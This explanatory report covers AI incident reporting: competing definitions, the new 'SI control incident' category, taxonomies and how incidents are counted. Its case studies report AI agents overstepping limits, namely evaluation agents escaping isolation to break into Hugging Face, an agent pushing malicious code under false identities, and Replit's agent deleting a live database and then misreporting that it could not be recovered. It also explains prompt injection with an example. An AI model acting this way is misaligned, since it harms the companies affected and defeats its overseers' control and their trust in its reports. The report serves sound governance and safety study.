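# Classifying and Reporting AI Incidents: The Standards and the Bodies That Would Keep Them

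## Why report AI incidents, and what would a standard settle?

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, and passing the record to someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, factories and food producers report accidents in much this way. The practice is newer in AI. The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit press reports, opened in 2020, and the European Union and California have since passed laws that require some AI companies to report the most serious events to a public authority. These arrangements developed separately and use different definitions, categories and forms. A reporting standard, an agreed written specification of how to report, could make them consistent. It would be voluntary unless a law or contract made it binding.

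An AI system in use usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If a bank answers customers with a chatbot from a software firm, the bank is the deployer and the software firm is the provider. When something goes wrong, each tends to hold only part of the evidence.

### What testing before release misses

Before releasing an AI system, providers run evaluations, which measure how it performs on prepared tasks, and red-teaming exercises, in which they hire people to attack it and try to make it misbehave. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that both methods check only for failures that someone has anticipated, under controlled conditions. After release, customers use the system for purposes nobody planned, attackers find new ways around its safeguards,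 and the system shows behaviour that no test revealed.

Tests can also miss rare faults that occur often in large-scale use. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but the fault will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

An AI system in use also drifts from the one its provider tested. In slides for a US government workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) linked AI failures closely to the setting, the data and the components around the model, and noted that things can go wrong later, during data updates, retraining or even the response to an earlier incident. Harm can occur without an attacker. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to give healthy eating tips, after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people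 seeking its help. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, compare the spread of AI to a vast experiment already under way, and argue that investigators should at least collect the observations.

Providers monitor their systems after release with automatic filters and periodic reviews of logs, but these miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of production incidents. This is weak evidence about harm, because the figure covers faults in running services, which may not have injured anyone. Harms spread thinly over many people are probably even harder for a company to detect, and some come to light only when an affected person complains.

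One reason to report AI incidents is to warn others. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach by the company's agents. The article also cites Anthropic's statement that a false tip from one of its models to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The author sells security services and has a view to promote, but the delays matter whatever one makes of the rest. An organisation that learns of an intrusion twelve weeks late may already have deleted the logs that would show what happened.

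A report to an outside body also creates accountability, because the company cannot quietly close the record. For this reason, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology study *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) covers only reports to an independent external organisation, leaving out internal bug trackers and customer complaints.

Learning from incidents takes longer and needs many reports. In transport, investigative boards look for the root causes of accidents, and regulators base safety measures on their findings. An investigator learns about one road and one driver from a single crash. According to Dixon and Frase, more than 736 reported crashes had been linked to Tesla's Autopilot by 2023, enough to look for what they had in common.

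### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "incident reporting" for three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) mainly to distinguish them.

Through information sharing, developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups continuously tell one another about weaknesses and threats, mostly before any particular event forces them to. In March 2025, for instance, the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange certain kinds of safety information, such as newly found ways to get past a model's safeguards.

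In incident reporting, a company sends a public authority a formal, one-way notice of an event that meets a set definition. Usually a law requires the notice. In California, a developer of the most advanced models normally has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of what state law calls a "critical safety incident".

Incident response means containing the damage, repairing the cause and returning to normal. The affected company's engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of it, often with incomplete information and little time. When the eating disorders association took Tessa offline, that was incident response, and it would have been even if nobody had filed a report.

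Mixing these up causes practical problems. If mentioning a weakness in a sharing group triggers a legal duty to report, companies will mention fewer weaknesses. If lawmakers require reports but fund nobody to act on them, the reports will go unused. A deadline that assumes the company has already found the root cause will lead to bad or late reports.

The Forum also concludes that near misses and other minor events belong mainly in voluntary sharing channels, because broad mandatory rules would bury the serious reports. Its members benefit from narrow rules, since they are among the companies that would have to report. The concern about volume is still reasonable, because any office receiving reports has limited staff. But the Forum's argument doesn't settle who would make sure that near misses are shared at all. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses,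 although mature high-risk industries treat such tracking as a formal part of detection.

### Three ways in which a report arrives

Dixon and Frase use "reporting" more broadly than the Forum does, to cover a report to any independent outside body, including a private database. They distinguish three kinds. In mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional group encourages reports, often under published guidelines, but does not require them. In citizen reporting, members of the public, journalists and watchdog organisations report what they have seen or read.

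The European and Californian laws make reporting mandatory. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The AI Incident Database uses citizen reporting. By September 2023, its editors had grouped 2,813 submitted reports into 547 incidents, because several news outlets often cover the same event.

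Each kind of reporting misses some incidents. Mandatory reporting catches only what the law lists. Voluntary reporting in American health care left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to Dixon and Frase. Citizen reporting depends heavily on the press, and incidents in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total, according to *AI Incidents*, a web page of the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Dixon and Frase therefore recommend combining all three under one set of minimum requirements. Combining them makes a common standard more necessary, since the same event may be reported in three ways.

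### Four things a standard can fix

A reporting standard can settle what counts as an incident, how people classify it, what a report contains, and who receives it and when. An invented case shows what happens without one.

A private hospital group uses a software company's AI assistant to draft the letters that patients take home. On 3 March the company updates the model, and the assistant starts sometimes writing "twice a day" where the doctor wrote "once a day". Forty letters contain the mistake. Pharmacists spot it in 39, but one patient takes the double dose and returns to hospital on 10 March for two nights. The hospital group switches the assistant off on 12 March, and the next day the company restores the earlier version. The hospital group and the company each write up the incident by their own rules.

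| | The software company's record | The hospital group's record |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | One incident: a fault in a product release | Forty incidents: one for each wrong letter |
| How it is classified | "Fault after update", medium severity | "Medication error": one serious, 39 minor |
| What the report contains | Model version, cause and repair; nothing about patients | Drug, dose and patient's condition; nothing about the model version |
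| Who receives it, and when | The company's own engineers, on 13 March | The health regulator, on 2 April |

Both records were kept honestly. An analyst who managed to obtain both would count 41 incidents, although there was only one fault and one injured patient. She might not notice that they describe the same failure, because they share no category, date or version number. If she then compared this assistant with a rival product whose hospital customers count only injuries, the same mistake on the same scale would appear as one incident for the rival, and this assistant would look forty times more dangerous.

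A standard would remove that distortion by having everyone count incidents the same way. Deciding which way is best is harder, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. People also disagree on the more basic question of what an incident is, chiefly on whether an event must cause actual harm to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

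The four items do not need the same degree of uniformity. Sidhu and colleagues argue that definitions must eventually be made uniform, because they determine who has a legal duty to do what, but that several classification systems can usefully exist side by side. In the invented case, for example, "fault after update" describes the cause and "medication error" describes the harm, so both labels are true and one record could carry both.

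Neither company could complete a full report alone, because only the software company knows which version was running and only the hospital knows what happened to the patient. A standard form would at least show each of them which parts the other must fill in, and a shared reference number would let a reader match the two partial reports. A rule on recipients and deadlines would settle where and when to send them. At present they could go to many places. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the AI Incident Database counted about 23 entities involved in incident reporting.

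Inconsistency makes it impossible to add cases up, follow a trend or compare two products, which is what a regulator or researcher would want a collection for. Dixon and Frase put the case for consistency too strongly, though, when they write that "Inconsistent data creates meaningless data." The hospital's idiosyncratic record would still help its pharmacists watch for the same mistake, and a single well-described case can teach a good deal.

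There is demand for such a standard among the people who would have to apply it. More than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society joined the May 2026 workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the recommendations from its sessions included common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) recorded repeated calls at earlier workshops for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including incident monitoring. Agreeing that a common format would help is easy, though, and commits nobody to a particular one.

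### The bodies, and a change of name

Several bodies might write such a standard, keep it up to date or collect the reports:

- NIST is a US government agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, including a widely used guide to handling cyberattacks.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's centre for AI and has experience of testing the most advanced models.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation through which national standards bodies agree on international standards.
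- The Frontier Model Forum consists of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its role is information sharing; it told the May workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.
- National AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI; one of them, Japan AISI, has written a framework for incident response on the premise that "incidents are inevitable".
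- The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents and follows incidents in the world's press.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, this applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and agencies need not alter older ones. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that SI has the meaning federal law already gives to AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. An "SI incident" is therefore an AI incident, and the term does not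 imply a more capable system. CAISI has accordingly become CAISSI, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* spells out as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition of SI, so the meaning could change.

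## What counts as an AI incident?

The definition of "AI incident" determines which events enter a record and, where a law relies on it, which events a company must report. Archives, lawmakers and government agencies have each written their own definitions, which differ on whether harm must actually occur, how serious it must be, and whether an incident can involve a system that its developer is still testing.

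### Public archives and the OECD

Public archives use the widest definitions, since a doubtful entry causes them few problems. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". Because the event need only be alleged and the system only implicated, editors can file a case from press reports before anyone has proved that the event happened or that the AI system caused it.

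Another archive, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also includes events that only might cause harm. But its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires the event to be sudden and to have become public. A recruitment filter that turns away older applicants unnoticed for five years fits that definition poorly, and a breach that a company keeps secret doesn't fit it at all.

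The OECD uses separate words for harm that has happened and harm that might. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

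- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Hazards include near misses and other AI-related risks that could lead to an incident. A hazard can therefore be an ongoing condition, such as a design flaw that has not yet caused harm.

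The four kinds of harm are broader than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, hate speech and disinformation under rights, and a company's financial losses or damaged reputation under property. One country could put a disrupted election under infrastructure and another under harm to communities. Harm can also occur before a model is released. A developer who trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright, and the infringement would already be an incident.

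The OECD defines two levels above the ordinary AI incident. A serious incident involves more severe versions of the same harms, such as a death. The next level up, an AI disaster, disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means, so two countries could adopt the OECD's text and still classify the same event differently.

### The legal definitions

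The European Union's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident", which triggers a provider's duty to report. Article 3(49) applies it to an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of Union law that protects fundamental rights;
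- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's thresholds are uneven. A two-day power cut is arguably reversible, so it might not qualify unless it also injured somebody or did serious damage. But any infringement of the fundamental-rights rules qualifies, however small, because the Act omits the word "serious" there. The OECD's definition of a serious incident, which Perset and Aranda aligned with a draft of the Act, requires a serious violation.

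The word "indirectly" matters because a doctor, clerk or driver usually stands between an AI system's advice and any harm. In the invented hospital case, the assistant wrote the wrong dose and the patient swallowed the tablets. If "indirectly" did not cover such cases, a provider could attribute most of these harms to whoever acted on the advice. The provider does not need proof of the connection, because under Article 73 of the EU AI Act the duty to report begins once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

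It is harder to say how long the causal chain may be. If someone is refused a loan because of a faulty credit score and later loses his business as a result, the wording alone does not show where the provider's responsibility ends. Lawmakers left such questions to guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, with clarified definitions and practical examples, and invited comments until 7 November.

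An event can meet the EU definition without being reportable under Article 73, because that article binds only providers of high-risk AI systems placed on the Union market. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, lists specific events instead of defining incidents in general. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

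- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

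The statute uses "catastrophic risk" only for dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York adopted California's term and definition in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A company operating in both states can now apply one test. Neither state nor the EU defines the general term "incident".

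### Attacks on AI and harm caused by AI

The definitions so far depend mostly on the consequences of an event. In May 2026, staff at the US standards agency NIST proposed dividing incidents by the role of the AI system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the agency's workshop, separates attacks on AI, where the system is the object, from harm that its use or failure causes, where it is the subject.

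An attack on AI compromises the security of the system itself. Someone might steal a model or poison its training data by planting misleading examples. The working definition comes from a US government cybersecurity playbook and covers any unlawful occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For AI-induced incidents, Raunak and Cihon required that the system's development, use or malfunction "caused harm", and noted that an agency might include only harm to national security and public safety. Their examples ranged from a criminal who gets help with a bioweapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

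The two halves treat close calls differently. An attack that nearly succeeds can count as an incident because it imminently jeopardised the system, but a malfunction that nearly hurts someone does not, because it caused no harm. The slides, which were only a working proposal, did not resolve this difference.

Some cases are also hard to classify as either attacks on AI or misuse of it. Raunak and Cihon listed model theft as an attack on AI, but they listed training an uncensored copy of a model on the original's outputs as misuse. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), another set of slides from the workshop, distinguished AI as "victim or target" from AI as a deceiver, such as one that writes more convincing fraudulent emails for an attacker. Under the May division such a fraud is misuse, although the cybersecurity staff who handle attacks will probably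 investigate it too.

NIST has kept the division. According to MeriTalk, it plans a Part A of its main incident-response guide for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That wording, "unintended actions", also appears in NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The phrase can cover agents that break their operators' rules with no attacker involved, a kind of event that had become prominent since the May workshop.

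### Control incidents, and why "uninstructed" matters

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, named that kind of event an "SI control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that maintain human oversight. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running code or sending messages.

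The definition doesn't require harm, or that the agent reached anyone outside the company. It covers development and evaluation as well as ordinary use. It also covers implicit limits, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action. For example, if a research agent has permission to read a software project's code and starts writing to the project's maintainers under a false name, that counts as an incident even if no written rule forbids false names.

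"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden line telling a company's purchasing agent to send the company's price list to an outside address. If the agent complies, it breaks its operator's rules, but the agencies class the action as instructed because an adversary directed it. They also class actions that result from a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed.

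The exclusion follows from the division made in May, when Raunak and Cihon listed prompt injection among attacks on AI. According to the agencies, a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident. The cause also affects what investigators should do. After a prompt injection, they look for the attacker and close the channel through which the hidden text arrived. After an uninstructed action, there is no attacker, so they have to examine the agent's training, its task instructions and the barriers around it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe the question as "whether the agent itself departed from its mandate". They expect the definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation even though the document is voluntary.

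Critics object that the line is hard to draw. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites an expert at BeyondTrust who says investigators usually don't know an agent's intent at the time, and have only its credentials, permissions and a record of its actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security and sponsored the article in which its expert made the point. The test, however, is whether someone directed the agent, not what the agent intended, and a full log of what it read will often contain the hidden instruction. The line is harder to draw in the first hours, before anyone has searched that log, and for victims who have no access to it. In TechRadar, the security executive who complained about late notification also takes the victims' position in calling the exclusion a blind spot. A company that has lost data is harmed just as much when a hidden instruction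 directed the agent.

Two borderline cases remain unclear. In the first, an injected instruction starts an agent on a forbidden course of action, and the agent then goes well beyond what the attacker asked, so only part of its conduct is instructed. The agencies' wording allows for this, since they say only that the instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. In the second, an agent acts on text from someone who is neither the operator nor an adversary. For example, a programmer's innocent installation notes might tell readers to switch off a security check, and an agent might do so. Read literally, the definition makes that action uninstructed.

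### One event, many answers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI began to contain the agents four days later, when it found that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

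METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Lebanon24, relaying MIT Technology Review at third hand, says instead that they were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

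In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September a US senator opened an inquiry into the breach. These accounts mention no injuries.

| Definition | What it turns on | Does the break-in count? | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm, with AI implicated | Yes | A break-in is at least near harm to a company's property |
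| AIAAIC | A sudden event that has become public | Yes | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| OECD incident | Actual harm from development, use or malfunction | Probably | An organisation's financial and reputational losses count as harm to property |
| OECD serious incident | Serious harm | Doubtful | No injury reported; the size of the losses would decide it |
| EU serious incident, Article 3(49) | One of four grave outcomes | Doubtful | It would need serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
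| EU duty under Article 73 | A high-risk system on the EU market | Almost certainly not | OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them as a high-risk system |
| California's critical safety incident | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Probably not | No injury reported; the deception clause is arguable |
| New York's critical safety incident | As in California | Probably not | Same definition |
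| NIST, May 2026: attack on AI | AI as the object | Doubtful | The agents were the attackers, though the victim hosts AI models |
| NIST, May 2026: AI-induced incident | Harm from use or malfunction | Probably | An agency that limited the term to national security and public safety might leave it out |
| SI control incident, October 2026 | Significant uninstructed actions that breach limits | Yes, in retrospect | The agencies published the definition three months later |
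| SI control near miss, October 2026 | A foreseeable risk of a control incident | No | The control incident itself happened |

Only the definition that US agencies wrote after the event fits it closely. The agents broke the limits of their task when they escaped an isolated exercise and attacked an outside company. Someone might argue that they were instructed to, since an evaluation of cybersecurity skills involves instructions to attack something, but the operator's instructions applied only to the exercise.

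Whether the incident counts under California's law depends on more than the number of agents and messages. The statute's exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had not designed the exercise to draw out deception. It would still have to be shown that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Using a forbidden message board breaks a control, but it is deceptive only if the agents concealed it or misrepresented it to the people or programs monitoring them. It is odd that, under a law aimed at frontier developers, about 700 agents can escape an evaluation and break into another company, and the developer's duty to report may depend on whether they hid what they were doing.

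In Europe, whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on what it damaged and on the system's stage of development. If the agents had exposed Europeans' personal data, that might count as an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. But Article 73 would not apply to agents still being tested, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider could still have to report such an event under Article 55 if that article covered the underlying model.

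Hugging Face's case is simpler, because the US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers any occurrence that unlawfully jeopardises an information system, whoever or whatever causes it. The events of those three days in July were therefore an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face, although they were a control incident for another company.

### Whether a near miss counts

The most persistent dispute is over events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC include them, and Dixon and Frase use "AI incident" for both actual harms and near misses. The OECD classifies them as hazards, and the EU's definition excludes them. The agencies' October document uses a separate term, "SI control near-miss", and recommends reporting them voluntarily.

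Part of the disagreement is only about words. The October US document defines a near miss as an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and a control incident need not harm anybody. The OECD defines a near miss as an event that could have led to actual harm. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and does no damage is therefore a full incident under the US document but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

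The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found such events in July 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, AI agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The article, an opinion piece, cites the episode to argue for structured reporting of near misses across borders, so that organisations using the same system can learn of failures that others discover. Under the October definition, however, the more significant of these actions would already be incidents, so someone searching an international collection for "near misses" might not find them in American records.

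Whether near misses count as incidents matters because they show which safeguards failed, or which one held when the others failed, without anyone having to be hurt. The TechRadar article also argues that companies using agents should publish their own near misses, because a lab can see what its agent attempted, but only the company can see what the attempt did inside its own systems.

People who want to leave near misses out of a mandatory definition worry about the volume of reports, as the Frontier Model Forum does, and about certainty. A company can usually find out whether a person went to hospital, but it has to judge whether an event "could plausibly" have sent someone there. The existing texts also differ on how close to harm an event must come. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, originally wrote of AI systems that "very nearly" caused harm, which is a stricter test than the OECD's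 "plausibly". In the hospital example, all 39 wrong letters that pharmacists caught might be plausible sources of harm, but only those for dangerous drugs came very near to causing it.

Organisations already work with definitions that require no harm, which weakens the certainty objection. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, for example, includes an "imminent threat of violation" of an organisation's own security policies. Lawmakers can also require reports of particular events even when nobody was hurt, as California did with deception by a model. A developer can check whether its model deceived it more easily than whether a vague danger came close, although California's clause still requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. The case for including near misses is much stronger for an archive or a voluntary exchange, which penalises nobody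 for a wrong call.

### One incident or many?

People who agree on what an incident is must still decide how to count incidents. Besides the question of recurring failures, Sidhu and colleagues leave open when a single incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people or across many separate deployments.

An analyst could reasonably count the UK tests as 1, 10 or 19 incidents. The institute published a single report on the episode, but it found unauthorised activity in 10 runs, which included 19 separate actions. The October definition gives a clearer answer for the Hugging Face break-in. It covers an occurrence involving "one or more" agents, so about 700 agents attacking the same company together make one incident. It is less clear how to count 700 agents that each make the same kind of breach in unconnected tests.

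Press totals raise similar doubts. A TechRadar article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, but its author's own tally puts the number most likely above 80. Some of the gap may be events the companies did not announce as incidents, and some may come from splitting one account into several instances. Without a shared unit for counting, readers cannot tell how much of the gap reflects secrecy.

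Incident rates have the same problem. Lebanon24, summarising the BeyondTrust article, reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 4 in every 100,000. In the UK tests the figure was 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in every 100. The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference. But the six incidents may also cover many runs, while the UK figure counts each run separately. If so, the two rates would not be comparable even under identical conditions.

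Each obvious way of counting incidents has drawbacks. Counting by cause, so that one fault is one incident, makes sense to engineers, but it gives a fault that injured one person the same weight as one that injured thousands. It also requires knowing the cause, which may take weeks to establish, and investigators may have to merge or split records when they find it. Counting every occurrence makes a widely used product look worse than a rarely used one with the same failure rate. Counting victims captures what matters most to the public, but it leaves out near misses and harms too diffuse for anyone to identify the people affected.

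Whether the law requires a report can depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose a faulty billing system takes 50 euros from each of 100,000 customers. No single loss is serious, but together they come to 5 million euros. Perset and Aranda explain that the OECD's definition includes the phrase "series of events" partly because an accumulation of small incidents could lead to a serious one. The EU's definition has no such phrase. A regulator could argue that one malfunction caused all the losses and so did serious harm to property, but a provider that treated each customer's loss as a separate incident might conclude that it had nothing to report.

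Article 73 requires incidents to be reported to the authorities of the member states where they occurred, so a single faulty update with victims in six countries could enter six national records. Adding up the national totals would then give six incidents, unless the records carried a shared reference to the update.

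## How are incidents sorted by cause, harm and severity?

Analysts need categories to find similar incidents or count them. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories, and a coder is the person or program that assigns them. Sidhu and colleagues divide AI incident taxonomies into those that sort incidents by cause and those that sort them by harm. Severity scales add a rating of how bad the harm was.

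Two events show how the schemes work. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and a false statement that the deletion could not be undone, which delayed recovery.

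Coders depend on the accounts they read, and the accounts of this event differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes it as the deletion of "all of a company's code", and one headline in the database's file also mentions a codebase. The fuller accounts describe the deletion of a database. This affects the coding because losing a database can also harm the people listed in it.

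### Sorting by cause

Press reports seldom explain what went wrong inside an AI system. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed a taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, called GMF, that lets experts infer the cause. GMF stands for goals, methods and failures. An expert first records the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, and then its methods, such as a transformer neural network (the design used in most language models). Finally, the expert records the technical causes of the failure, such as "concept drift", in which the patterns a system learned gradually stop matching the world.

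The coder starts with the system's goal, which is the easiest to know because it is usually clear from press reports. The coder then looks up which methods were used in earlier incidents by systems with the same goal, and combines this with technical knowledge to infer the likely methods and failure causes, which are harder to know. The coder marks each label "known" if nearly certain of it or "potential" if they have above-average confidence, links it to a passage in the reports, and explains the choice in a comment.

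Pittaras and McGregor applied this scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and 51% of the labels were "potential". The proportion was probably higher among failure causes, since goals are nearly always known. A ranking of common failure causes would therefore rest largely on informed guesses. An early guess may also make the same guess more likely later, because coders consult earlier labels when they assign new ones. The "potential" marks guard against this only if analysts keep them when they count. The average incident also received 3.78 failure causes, so adding up the causes gives a total far larger than the number of incidents.

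GMF's list of tags is open, so coders can add a new technology when it appears, but two coders may choose different words for the same fault. A closed list goes out of date as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a method-based taxonomy written before transformers.

The MIT causal taxonomy is much simpler. Researchers developed it to classify risks described in the literature, and the AI Incident Database now also applies it to incidents. It has three fields:

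- entity: whether a human, an AI system or something else is presented as the main cause;
- intent: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or other;
- timing: whether it occurred before deployment, after deployment, or other.

A coder can fill in all three fields from an ordinary news story. But the fields allow only 27 combinations, and an engineer would learn little from any of them about how to prevent a recurrence.

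### Sorting by harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed the AI Harm Framework, which separates tangible harm from intangible harm. Tangible harm must involve observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm includes violations of someone's rights. The framework also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, so an annotator can include a near miss without recording it as an injury. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* leaves users to customise the framework for their own data and gives a version for the AI Incident Database as an example.

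The tool that Mylius (2025) built for the database, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, uses ten harm categories based on CSET's work. Five cover injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, harm to democracy and loss of privacy.

The MIT domain taxonomy has seven domains, which MIT's researchers had divided into 24 subdomains by 2026:

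- discrimination and toxicity: discrimination, toxic content, unequal performance;
- privacy and security: loss of privacy, security vulnerabilities;
- misinformation: false information, loss of a shared sense of reality;
- malicious actors and misuse: disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams;
- human-computer interaction: overreliance and unsafe use, loss of human agency;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, devaluation of human creativity, competitive dynamics, governance failure, environmental harm;
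- AI system safety, failures and limitations: misalignment, dangerous capabilities, lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, AI welfare, multi-agent risks.

Sidhu and colleagues place this taxonomy in the harm family, but parts of it, such as "malicious actors" and "lack of robustness", describe causes. Mylius added the ten harm categories because the domains cover types of risk and have no specific category for deaths, financial loss or property damage.

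### Severity scales

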